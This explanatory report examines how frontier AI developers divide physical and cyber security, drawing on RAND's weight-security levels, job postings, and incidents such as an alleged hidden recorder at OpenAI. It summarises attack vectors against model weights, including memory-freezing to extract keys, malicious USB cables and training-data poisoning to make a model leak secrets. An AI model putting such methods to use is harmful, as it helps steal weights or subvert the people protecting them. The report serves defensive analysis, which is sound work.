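# The divide between physical and cyber security teams at frontier AI developers

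## What do the physical and cyber security teams each protect?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Like most large companies, they usually divide security between two teams. The physical security team is responsible for buildings, guards, badges, cameras and people's safety. The cyber security team is responsible for networks, accounts, devices and software, and usually answers to a chief information security officer (CISO). Some companies also have a chief security officer (CSO), who may oversee all security or only the physical side.

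The division makes sense for most purposes, because running a guard force and running a network take different skills. It causes trouble at seams, where a threat passes from one team's responsibility to the other's and no one is in charge of the whole. An employee crosses a seam by copying files at a desk and walking out with them, as does a visitor who leaves a small device plugged into a printer.

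### One copy of the weights

The two most important assets at an AI developer are model weights and compute. Model weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. Compute is the specialized chips, servers and data centers used to train and run models.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US nonprofit research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights of such a model could run it for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Compute is harder to carry off but easy to misuse. For example, flaws in Ray, a software framework that many AI companies run, let intruders steal computing time to mine cryptocurrency.

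Model weights are software, but every copy is stored on hardware in a building. When a copy is on a drive in a data center, the cyber team encrypts it, keeps the key in a separate system and decides which accounts can access it. The physical team, or the cloud provider that owns the site, is responsible for the doors, cages and guards. RAND accepts a standard cloud provider's physical security against modest threats. Against stronger attackers, it recommends that the developer or a high-end security firm run physical security instead of the building's owner.

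To run the model, software decrypts the weights and loads them into the chips' memory. The cyber team normally handles this step because it happens inside the machine. But encryption no longer protects the weights once they are loaded, and a person at the rack can attack them in ways a remote hacker can't. RAND describes attackers who freeze a computer's memory with liquid nitrogen and restart the machine to read the encryption keys left behind. Confidential computing, which keeps data inside a sealed part of the hardware even during use, would reduce this risk, but RAND noted in 2024 that the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attack. The cyber team could therefore protect the weights in use only if the physical team kept strangers away from the rack.

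The cyber team is normally responsible for backups that engineers make, if it knows they exist. RAND warns that backups, leftover training snapshots and researchers' "temporary" copies may have weaker protection than the original. It gives the example of a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee who mishandled records on 17.5 million people by keeping them on a laptop, which was then stolen.

Eventually the drive wears out. The cyber team typically writes the rule for wiping it, while data center technicians or a disposal contractor handle the drive itself. If they throw it away intact, an attacker can take it from a bin without getting past a password or a guard. RAND observes that this is an easy and low-risk opportunity for an attacker.

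### Badges, alerts and the watch for insiders

A badge system consists of the cards, readers, controllers and database that control who may open which door and record each attempt. *Physical Access Control Systems 101*, a US government guide, describes how an employee presents a card to a reader, which sends the card's data to a control panel. The panel checks the data against a database of credential holders, grants or denies access, and signals both the door and a central server, which logs the event. The Security Industry Association (2024) lists the parts of the door as a lock, a switch that senses whether the door is open, and a request-to-exit device, which signals to the controller that someone is leaving from inside. Together these produce a running log of entries such as "Access Granted" or "Door Forced Open", which staff can filter by person, place and time. The log shows that a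 card opened a door, but not who carried the card or who else followed them in.

Controlling entry involves more than badges. The Interagency Security Committee's *Facility Access Control* (2025), written for US federal buildings, covers the path from the employee and visitor entrance, through security screening, to the first point of authentication into nonpublic space.

The badge system is also a set of computers and has their weaknesses. RAND mentions researchers who used a flaw in one lock maker's software to copy hotel master keys. The badge system therefore needs the patching and monitoring that the cyber team normally does, even though the physical team buys and runs it.

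A security operations center is the group that watches for trouble around the clock. On the cyber side, software alerts its analysts to events such as a sign-in from an unexpected country or an unusually large file transfer. The analysts discard the false alarms and start the response to the real ones. They rely on network logs, which record sign-ins, connections, file access and data transfers. Physical security teams often have their own control room for cameras, door alarms and emergencies, sometimes with nearly the same name. Unless someone has connected the two, analysts in one room cannot see events reported to the other.

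Insiders are the hardest people for either team to spot. An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it or is pressured or tricked into doing so. An insider-risk program uses people and tools to look for, investigate and limit such misuse. CISA's *Insider Threat*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, divides the work into four steps: define the threat, detect and identify people whose behavior raises concern, assess them, and manage the case. RAND's version for AI developers includes background checks on all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights, and training in how to report suspicions. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest.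 Network logs don't record that kind of evidence, but the finding identifies no such warning from colleagues in most cases.

An insider-risk program therefore cannot belong to one team alone. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* describes January 2026 guidance that combines physical security, cybersecurity, personnel awareness and community partnerships. The revised edition of CISA's main guide similarly adds material on AI and remote work as well as on access control, visitor screening and involuntary departures, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

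### RAND's list of attacks and its five levels

The SL1-to-SL5 scale now used for the security of model weights comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, searched for real cases, and identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. The list covers only theft and copying, not sabotage of a model or misuse of it through the ordinary product.

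RAND does not label each category as physical, human or digital, but its descriptions make the sorting fairly easy.

| Category | Vectors | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Digital | Exploiting a flaw in software that no one has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Digital and human | Tricking an employee out of a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Digital | Forging a sign-in token |
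| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Mostly digital | Finding a forgotten backup |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Digital | Imitating a model by training on its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Mixed | Tapping a cable, or reading a key from a device's electrical emissions |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Physical | Posing as a janitor to plant a device that records keystrokes |
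| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Mixed | Entering through an air-conditioning contractor's account |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Human | Bribing, blackmailing or planting an employee |

RAND classes the first four categories, with 15 vectors, as digital cybersecurity. The last four, which cover physical, human, supply-chain and eavesdropping attacks, contain 18, nearly half the list. These counts don't measure how often attackers use each method, but a CISO whose authority stops at the network would have only partial control over a large share of them. The estimates for those 18 are also less certain, because experts gave widely varying answers about how feasible they were, while largely agreeing about the digital attacks.

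RAND concludes that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, which matters when physical and cyber security are split between teams. For example, excellent software security does not stop a bribed technician with a key to the server room.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they have, and defined a security level to match each. The benchmarks for every level include both digital and physical measures.

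| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some physical measures | Some digital measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur: one person, several days, up to $1,000 | A cloud provider's guarded data center | Encrypted weights, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist: one skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Logged visitors; office cameras and guards | Weights on servers only; hardware security keys for sign-in |
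| SL3 | Crime syndicate: ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Two locked or staffed barriers; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Few copies; narrow software interfaces; two people to approve sensitive code |
| SL4 | Standard operation by a leading state: 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | No one person or pair can reach the machines without further approval; no phones nearby | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
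| SL5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state: 1,000 experts, years, up to $1 billion | Armed guards; no one works alone; frequent inspection of devices | A fully isolated network or specialized tamperproof hardware |

The scale doesn't cover insider threats until SL3. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, so a developer could meet the whole SL2 benchmark and still be vulnerable to its own staff. At SL3, two people must approve changes to sensitive code. This is a form of two-person control, which requires two authorized people for a sensitive action. SL5 extends the requirement to physical presence, so even authorized staff may not work on the system alone.

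The levels are a calibration tool, and RAND says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The benchmarks are also much more specific about what an organization should have in place than about who should be in charge, so a company with separate physical and cyber security teams has to decide that for itself.

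### Why offices matter as well as data centers

The weights run to terabytes, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves a machine, though this doesn't protect a secret short enough to fit in a sentence. One of RAND's suggestions is to cap outgoing data at less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the RAND framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They can be found in code and documents, but also in meetings, on whiteboards and in researchers' heads. Participants in the study's workshop said that some of the most valuable insights, such as the attention mechanism behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

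The new report keeps the nine categories and the five attacker classes, lists 44 attack vectors, and defines five insight security levels. Six vectors are new. One is digital: corrupting training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The other five concern people and places:

- former employees who carry knowledge away
- elicitation, in which someone steers an innocent-seeming conversation toward a secret
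- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- shoulder surfing, or reading a screen over someone's shoulder

Four categories contained 18 of the 38 vectors in the 2024 list and 29 of the 44 in the 2026 list. Their share rose partly because the later list has fewer entries for conventional hacking.

Old-fashioned spying methods work well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries. In 91 percent of attempts, hired testers captured sensitive information just by looking, about half of them in under 15 minutes. They also cite Australian intelligence officers who posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor in 2004 and planted listening devices in the cabinet room. The physical security team sees a building contractor with a pass as a visitor, and the cyber team doesn't see the contractor at all unless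 a device he hides connects to the company's network, which it doesn't have to do.

The defenses therefore differ from those used in network security. The third insight level calls for windows that outsiders cannot see through and clear desks, and the fourth adds soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals. Some of the study's experts with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that the advanced physical measures were necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential against states. This is evidence of a difference in outlook, but a study with only 20 participants cannot settle who is right. The difference is still a practical problem for a company with two security teams, because whoever controls the budget is likely to hold one of these outlooks.

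### Convergence and the four kinds of seam

The security profession has for years discussed merging the two teams as a remedy for this divide, under the name of convergence. The ASIS Foundation's *The State of Security Convergence in the United States, Europe, and India*, a 2019 survey, defined convergence as getting security functions "to work together seamlessly" and closing the gaps between them. About a quarter of respondents had merged the two functions. The survey added that fully converged functions generally report to one security leader and often share practices, processes and responsibility for strategy.

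The first half of that definition is circular, because if only teams without gaps count as converged, convergence cannot fail to close gaps. The second half is more useful because it describes something an outsider could check. It defines convergence as placing physical and cyber security under one leader with a shared strategy and shared processes. Teams that exchange alerts and hold joint exercises under separate leaders have not converged in this sense, though their coordination may work well.

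How much a single leader would help depends on the kind of gap between the teams. In some cases, each team has only half the relevant information. For example, the badge system records an engineer entering a lab at 3 a.m. and the network log records a large download there ten minutes later, but nobody compares the two. Merging the teams under one leader makes it easier to order that comparison, but someone still has to connect the records and monitor them.

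An authority seam exists where no one has the authority to act for both teams. For example, the CISO might suspend a contractor's account on Friday evening, but only the head of physical security can cancel the contractor's badge, which still opens the door on Saturday. Convergence, which puts both teams under a single leader, addresses this kind of seam most directly, provided that the leader or a deputy on duty can act at once.

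An asset seam is a gap in the protection of an object that belongs to both teams. For example, guards watch the server room door and engineers watch the server's software, but nobody is assigned to check the back of the machine for unfamiliar cables. RAND points to a USB cable, sold for $180, that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Reorganizing the teams will not close this gap unless someone is also given the job of checking for such cables.

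A company seam arises when another company owns the building that houses a developer's servers. The landlord's guard can admit a repair crew to the server room, and the developer learns of the visit only if the landlord reports it. Merging the developer's own physical and cyber security teams does not remove this seam, because the guard works for another firm and takes instructions from the developer only as far as a contract allows.

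## How do the leading AI developers organize the two teams?

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to divide security differently. OpenAI recruits for physical and cyber security under separate headings, and its physical team describes its mission as protecting people. Anthropic's physical team is part of a wider security department and is responsible for insider risk, although another team in the department also seems to handle insider cases. Most of this information comes from job advertisements, which are useful but easy to read too much into.

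### What a job advertisement can prove

A job advertisement is good evidence that a company wanted to fill a position, and of the team's name and the intended duties. Sometimes it also gives the boss's title. It is weak evidence of how the work is done in practice, because the company may never have filled the job or may have reorganized since, and copies can stay on job boards after the original is taken down. Even the job title can change within an advertisement. Anthropic's *Head of Protective Services* refers to the job as "Protective Services Program Manager" within a paragraph. OpenAI's *Head of Operations, Corporate Security* (2026), a February advertisement copied on a job board, later refers to the head as a director.

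A team's absence from a job posting's list of colleagues shows very little about whether the role involves working with that team. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* lists HR, Legal and "peer investigative teams" as the engineer's colleagues but omits Corporate Security, the company's physical security team. However, another posting from the same Security team, for an investigator, names Physical Security as a group the investigator would work with.

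Pay is also a poor guide to who can overrule whom. OpenAI offered between $266,000 and $385,000 for the insider-threat engineer, and between $162,400 and $225,000 for a regional lead in data center physical security, but the gap may only reflect what software engineers can earn elsewhere.

### OpenAI's two teams

OpenAI lists its guards, badge systems and offices under Corporate Security. The head of operations in San Francisco oversees the guard force, sets standards for access control, manages visitor policy and runs the local part of a "Global Security Operations Center", a control room for physical rather than cyber security. The job reports to the vice president of Corporate Security, and its named partners are the Workplace, Real Estate, Executive Protection, Legal and People teams.

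Physical security work is close to policing. OpenAI's job posting *Corporate Security Operations Manager, Mountain View* asks for at least 15 years of experience in law enforcement or corporate security. The manager leads armed and unarmed guards supplied by contractors, and the job is not mainly investigative.

More surprisingly, OpenAI's Corporate Security team also covers data centers. The listing for a *Data Center Physical Security Regional Lead* opens with the team's usual mission, the protection of "all OpenAI employees and executives", although data centers hold many chips and few people. The duties further down also cover facilities and assets, and include vehicle barriers, secure doors and mantraps (small lobbies where one door must close before the next opens). The opening is probably a standard paragraph that recruiters paste into every Corporate Security listing, so it isn't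 evidence that OpenAI leaves its chips unguarded. But it suggests that the company gave its data centers to a team whose stated purpose was protecting people, without updating that purpose.

The regional lead would also run software that combines alarms, door records and video, all from the physical side, in one live display. A guard watching it could see that a technician had opened a server cage, but the description doesn't mention any information about what the technician then did on the machine. To connect the equipment to the company network, the lead would "work with IT and security teams", wording that implies the cyber team is separate from the lead's own.

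The same lead would be responsible for maintaining and upgrading the cameras and badge readers. OpenAI's wording could lead each team to think that the other is patching the software, though the company may well have an internal rule that assigns the task.

Security, OpenAI's cyber team, describes its job as protecting the company's "technology, people, and products". Both teams say they protect people, but only Security's mission mentions technology. The insider-threat engineer would write and tune rules to detect suspicious behavior, including abuse of access and theft of intellectual property. OpenAI asks for experience with operating systems, cloud services and programming, and doesn't mention badges or cameras. The engineer's tools should catch a large download at 3 a.m., but Corporate Security would have the record of who entered the lab.

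At least one OpenAI job, the *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* in Security, is meant to combine door records and visitor logs with evidence from devices, shipping and purchasing. OpenAI wants candidates who have led investigations across "cyber, physical, operational, human, and external partner domains", which is very close to the experience needed to investigate incidents that cross the boundary between the physical and cyber security teams.

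But the stated remit is unreleased products, prototypes, confidential hardware and manufacturing, and doesn't include model weights. OpenAI was also still "seeking to build" the capability when it advertised. The company evidently recognizes that a prototype leak can leave evidence with both teams. Someone there has probably applied the same thinking to weights, but the advertisements don't confirm it.

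### Who leads OpenAI's teams?

OpenAI's two security leaders come from different professions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (July 2025) identifies its CISO as Dane Stuckey, previously head of security at the software company Palantir. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that in August 2025 OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as global head of corporate security.

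Neither account names the executive to whom Stuckey or Mahairas reports. In the February 2026 advertisement, an unnamed vice president heads Corporate Security. This could be Mahairas under a slightly different title, or someone else. It is also unclear from these sources whether an executive from outside both teams, such as a head of product, now leads any of the work on securing internal systems.

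The missing reporting lines matter for authority seams, where neither team's head can act for both. In every company, the two teams' reporting lines meet at the chief executive or lower. If Stuckey and Mahairas have the same boss, that person could order an account and a badge canceled together on a Friday evening. If they don't, the request has to go to more senior people, who are busier and know less about either system. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the US National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board, but board members don't normally make this kind of decision.

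### Anthropic's single department

Anthropic's physical security team is called Global Safety, Intelligence and Security (GSIS). In its advertisement for a head of protective services, Anthropic describes GSIS as "part of the Anthropic security department" and gives it responsibility for physical risks to people, assets, operations and reputation. In OpenAI's listings, by contrast, the two teams appear side by side, with no department containing both.

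GSIS also does more than manage guards and access control. The fullest description, in Anthropic's advertisement for a *Head of Resilience Operations, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, reposted on a job board, lists intelligence, executive protection, investigations, travel, events, security technology, workplace safety and crisis management. The resilience head would report to the Head of GSIS and manage access control, visitors and contract guards at every Anthropic office. A peer in the team leads "Intelligence/Investigations/Insider Risk". Anthropic therefore places insider risk in the same team as its guards, whereas OpenAI advertises its insider-threat work under Security.

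In principle, this gives an Anthropic investigator more direct access to the badge records. The investigator also needs the network logs, and Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* describes someone who would interview employees and analyze logs from the company's monitoring software. The investigator would work closely with IT, Legal, HR and the Detection and Response team. Anthropic asks for "comfort operating across organizational boundaries", which suggests that employees notice these boundaries in their work.

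Detection and Response also seems to handle insider threats. A recruitment guide for security engineers at Anthropic describes a team called Incident Response, Investigations and Intelligence (i3), which leads the response to incidents "from external attacks to insider threats". The guide places i3 under Detection and Response and doesn't mention GSIS.

The guide's origin is uncertain. It names no publisher and is hosted on Netlify, which anyone can use, rather than on Anthropic's own site. Some of its contents match Anthropic's advertisements, including Detection and Response and an unusual benefit, matching employees' equity donations, though a stranger could have copied those details. It reads like a genuine document that a recruiter put together for candidates, but it deserves less weight than a page Anthropic published under its own name. Even if it is genuine, it might omit GSIS simply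 because it is written for engineers and GSIS hires few of them.

If the guide is accurate, a single insider case could involve at least four groups in one department. Suppose that Anthropic suspected a researcher of copying weights:

- The insider-risk team would interview the researcher and the researcher's colleagues.
- i3 would trace what the researcher's accounts had done.
- A team called Identity and Secrets, which the guide puts in charge of the systems that protect model weights, would presumably cut off access to them.
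- Resilience Operations would cancel the badge.

Sharing a department doesn't make these steps happen in the right order. The researcher might learn of the inquiry from the interview and still have a working account that afternoon. This problem should be easier to fix within one department, because its head could name one person to run the case and the others would have to cooperate. The advertisements don't name that head or the Head of GSIS, and they don't give the reporting line between the two. On this evidence, Anthropic meets part of the definition of convergence. It has a shared department, but public evidence of shared processes is harder to find.

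In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety and security goals, Anthropic says that many of the goals need people in many departments to coordinate "across reporting lines", and that it publishes them partly to force this coordination. The remark covers all of Anthropic's safety work and doesn't single out GSIS and the cyber teams, but it shows that the company considers its internal boundaries an obstacle worth planning around.

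Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made before its shares began trading in November 2026, is more useful for understanding threats than team structure. Constantin quotes its warning that people using false identities have applied for jobs at the company and will probably continue to. Anthropic also warned that governments and competitors might put pressure on employees after they join. The company has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles. In 2025 it also set up an advisory council, outside the chain of command, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

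The table sets out the two arrangements.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security team | Corporate Security | GSIS |
| Place in the company | Listed apart from Security | Inside the security department |
| Stated mission of the physical team | Protecting employees and executives | Reducing physical risks to people, assets, operations and reputation |
| Insider work | Security | GSIS, and apparently i3 |
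| Data center sites | Corporate Security | Not among the resilience head's duties, which cover offices |
| Known reporting line | Head of operations to vice president of Corporate Security | Head of resilience operations to Head of GSIS |
| Named leaders | Stuckey (CISO, as of July 2025); Mahairas (corporate security) | None named in the advertisements |
| Not established | Whom Stuckey and Mahairas report to | Whom the CISO and the Head of GSIS report to |

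Anthropic has a separate Data Center Security Engineering team, so the absence of data centers from one GSIS job in the table does not mean that nobody looks after them.

The reporting lines at Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have not been established. Constantin describes a restricted building at Meta but not the people who run it. The contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic is no guide to how the other developers organize their teams. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are much older and larger companies, and they built their security organizations for other businesses.

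### Locked rooms at OpenAI and Meta

The developers have been restricting access within their offices as well as their networks. By July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI was developing sensitive projects under a system called "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project can see its code and data or discuss it. The company had used the system for its o1 model. It had also installed fingerprint checks at sensitive labs, blocked internal systems from connecting to the internet without approval, and disconnected part of its infrastructure from outside networks.

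By November 2026, OpenAI also restricted access to physical spaces. Constantin describes "tented spaces" and turnstiles at its offices, with private and public meeting rooms in separate areas under different access rules. Constantin also mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, a threat that restrictions on files would not stop. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice presidents need advance approval to visit.

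Fingerprint checks tie an entry to a person and not just to a card, but they don't stop an authorized person from holding the door for a colleague. Turnstiles help with that, since they usually let through one person at a time.

A tent also depends on two matching lists, one of who can enter the room and one of who can open the files. Under OpenAI's division of work, the lists probably belong to different teams. When an engineer leaves a project, someone has to remove their name from both. If the cyber team does so but Corporate Security isn't told, the engineer loses access to the files but can still walk in and read the whiteboard. There is no public evidence that this has happened at OpenAI, but it becomes more likely as projects multiply and people move between them.

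Even when tenting works, it can keep researchers from information they need. One person told the Financial Times in 2025 that "you either had everything or nothing", although access later became more selective. Researchers who can't reach what they need have a reason to get around the rules, for example by asking a friend on the project to describe a result over lunch. Neither security team can see these workarounds.

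### The attack on OpenAI's headquarters

The events of April 10, 2026 make Corporate Security's concern with people easier to understand. Authorities allege that at about 4 a.m. a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, setting fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*).

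The building's security staff approached him. They told investigators that he said he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Police arrested him and recovered incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document about the danger of AI that also threatened Altman. No one was hurt. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives.

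None of this would have appeared in a network log as it happened, and even a company with excellent security software could not have responded to it with software alone. The attack also involved two separate physical security jobs, protecting an executive's home and guarding an office. OpenAI's head of operations treats Executive Protection as a partner team. It would have helped the guards at headquarters to hear about the fire before the man arrived, but the published account doesn't show whether they heard in time.

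Protecting people competes with protecting model weights, mostly for money and attention. A security chief who has just seen a man with kerosene at the front door will want more guards at entrances and more protection for executives, and few people would object. Checking the backs of servers for unfamiliar cables is less urgent on any given day, and if nobody does it, the lapse may go unnoticed for months.

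The two aims sometimes conflict more directly. If a fire had started inside the headquarters, the guards' first duty would have been to get everyone out and let firefighters in, which would have meant opening doors that a team protecting secrets would rather keep shut. Someone already inside could have used the confusion to steal a laptop. A sensible plan saves people first and then checks what is missing, and both teams have to agree on it beforehand. OpenAI also asks its head of operations to keep the workplace "welcoming", a third aim that turnstiles make harder to meet.

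Protecting people does not always compete with protecting secrets, though. A Russian now faces charges of stalking Palantir employees, a case that Constantin groups with espionage against technology companies. Someone who follows an engineer home may want to hurt or recruit the engineer. A guard who notices the person's car can't tell which, and the insider-risk team would want to hear about it in either case.

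### How well does either arrangement protect the weights?

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop a criminal syndicate and the first to cover insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

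Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the newspaper that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), she recommends isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can reach. She accepts that these steps could slow model development.

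Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal, who writes for a small technology news site. The objection is reasonable, particularly where physical and cyber security meet. Outside reviewers can learn that a company has guards, badges and a monitoring team, but they would have trouble finding out whether an employee's badge stops working when their account is disabled. The rating could therefore be too harsh if Anthropic has defenses it doesn't publicize, or too lenient if its defenses work together less well than they appear to on paper. The published accounts also don't specify whether the companies fell short on physical or digital measures.

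Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 makes the rating more believable. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the 186-page document, describes its appendix on the security of model weights. Anthropic designed its current protections to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws, and says that no frontier developer currently can.

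The part of that concession about insiders matters more for a company with two kinds of security team. A state's hackers are mainly the cyber team's problem until they recruit someone inside, but a capable insider is a problem for both teams from the first day because they have a valid badge, a valid account and some knowledge of what each team watches. Although RAND's scale and Anthropic's categories don't match exactly, "just below SL3" roughly describes a company that can stop criminal gangs but not sophisticated insiders.

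Anthropic lists ten controls on access to weights. One is two-person control, so an insider needs either an accomplice or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. Others include limits on outgoing data, hardware keys for signing in, hourly sign-in checks for the most powerful cloud accounts, and central monitoring for unusual activity. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, and outsiders can't tell which six.

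A cyber team would run all ten measures. The list includes no guards, locked cages or searches for hidden devices. Anthropic also has physical measures, as its hiring for GSIS makes clear, and may have described some elsewhere in the report. But the physical team hardly appears in the list, which shows how the company explains its protection of weights to the public.

The report also describes contractors with legitimate access who misused it. They worked for data-labeling vendors, whose workers rate and correct a model's answers, and exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, which they used for things outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters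 off*, and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any model weights. The cyber team deserves credit for responding quickly, but its own monitoring hadn't detected the problem. Because the contractors worked for other companies, Anthropic's guards and badge readers would have had little chance of detecting them.

Anthropic has since given physical security more prominence. In an October 2026 update to its roadmap, it described a prototype of its main systems under "extreme security practices", including isolation from outside networks. It spent most of the effort measuring how much the isolation would slow people down, and "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls". Leaving those controls until later is defensible for a prototype, but their absence would be a serious gap in a finished system, because an attacker who can no longer get in over the internet has more reason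 to send someone into the building.

In the same update, Anthropic added data center physical security to a list of improvements it hopes to mostly finish by July 1, 2027. It said it did this because it is now building its own data centers.

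## What did each team see in the insider cases at AI companies?

In the two best-documented cases, at OpenAI and Google, the physical and cyber security teams would each have held part of the evidence before anyone combined it. Combining it earlier would probably have helped less than one might expect. At OpenAI, a camera in one room might have helped more than any comparison of records. At Google, the engineer had taken most of the files about seven months before the badge records became useful.

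### A recorder behind a television

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Nine days later the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not yet gone to trial.

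That account comes from a criminal complaint, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) adds details from an FBI agent's sworn statement. The dates of Alfozan's questions to an internal AI tool come from the BBC, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). OpenAI has not published which team held which record, so the table's last column is an inference from how the company divides the work.

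| Date (2026) | What prosecutors allege | Who would have held the signal |
|---|---|---|
| August 17 to September 16 | Alfozan asks an internal AI tool about buildings, room sizes, calendars, and where executives and outside partners meet | Cyber team, in the tool's logs |
| September | He appears near the conference room on 10 different days | Physical team, on office cameras |
| September 24 to 30 | A chatbot account linked to his wife asks how to build, encrypt and hide a recorder | The chatbot's provider, which prosecutors have not named |
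| About September 28 | He is near the room from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. and installs the device | Physical team, on cameras outside the room; the room itself has none |
| September 30 | Staff find the device | Probably the physical team first |
| October 5 | A newly installed camera films him looking behind the television; he leaves a bag containing a second recorder in a printer room | Physical team |
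| October 9 | The FBI arrests him | Both teams and the FBI |

Nothing public suggests that anyone connected these records before September 30. Gioino asked OpenAI whether the questions to the internal tool had raised an alert before the discovery, but the company had not replied when the article appeared.

Alfozan's questions about meeting rooms look like the strongest early signal. Some were ordinary, since any engineer might want a room for six, but others were harder to explain, such as "can you list today's meeting in this room". According to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He allegedly wanted to know which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers.

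The physical team had recordings of Alfozan in September, but they did not amount to a warning about him. Ten days near a room means little if his desk was down the hall, and the published accounts don't give the desk's location. Guards also rarely watch office footage for one employee's habits. They usually search it afterward, once they have a place or a name to look for.

It is also unclear how he got in. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, and prosecutors say he had no authority to enter it. None of the accounts mentions a lock or a badge reader on the door. If there was neither, the restriction was only a rule, and breaking it would have left no record. Alfozan allegedly entered again on October 5, after the discovery, although OpenAI may have deliberately left the room accessible to see who came back for the recorder.

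The device was hidden behind a television, which both teams had reason to check. One of the chatbot prompts was a request to make the USB connection "power-only". ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports the allegation that the employee set up the device so that it would not show in the television's settings. An engineer checking the television's software would probably have found nothing wrong, but someone looking behind the screen would have found a circuit board inside a wad of toilet paper.

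No one has shown that the recorder captured a conversation. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files. The company and the Justice Department describe the contents as encrypted, while the FBI agent stated only that they "may have been".

### How OpenAI traced the device

In a short explanation quoted in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company "used our models to understand the device and where it had come from". This led OpenAI to a specific employee, whom it reported to the FBI and fired. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, though the hardware was a commercial board from a company in Shenzhen. OpenAI also said it had evidence that the employee planned to plant more devices, and the prompts do mention a second and a third unit.

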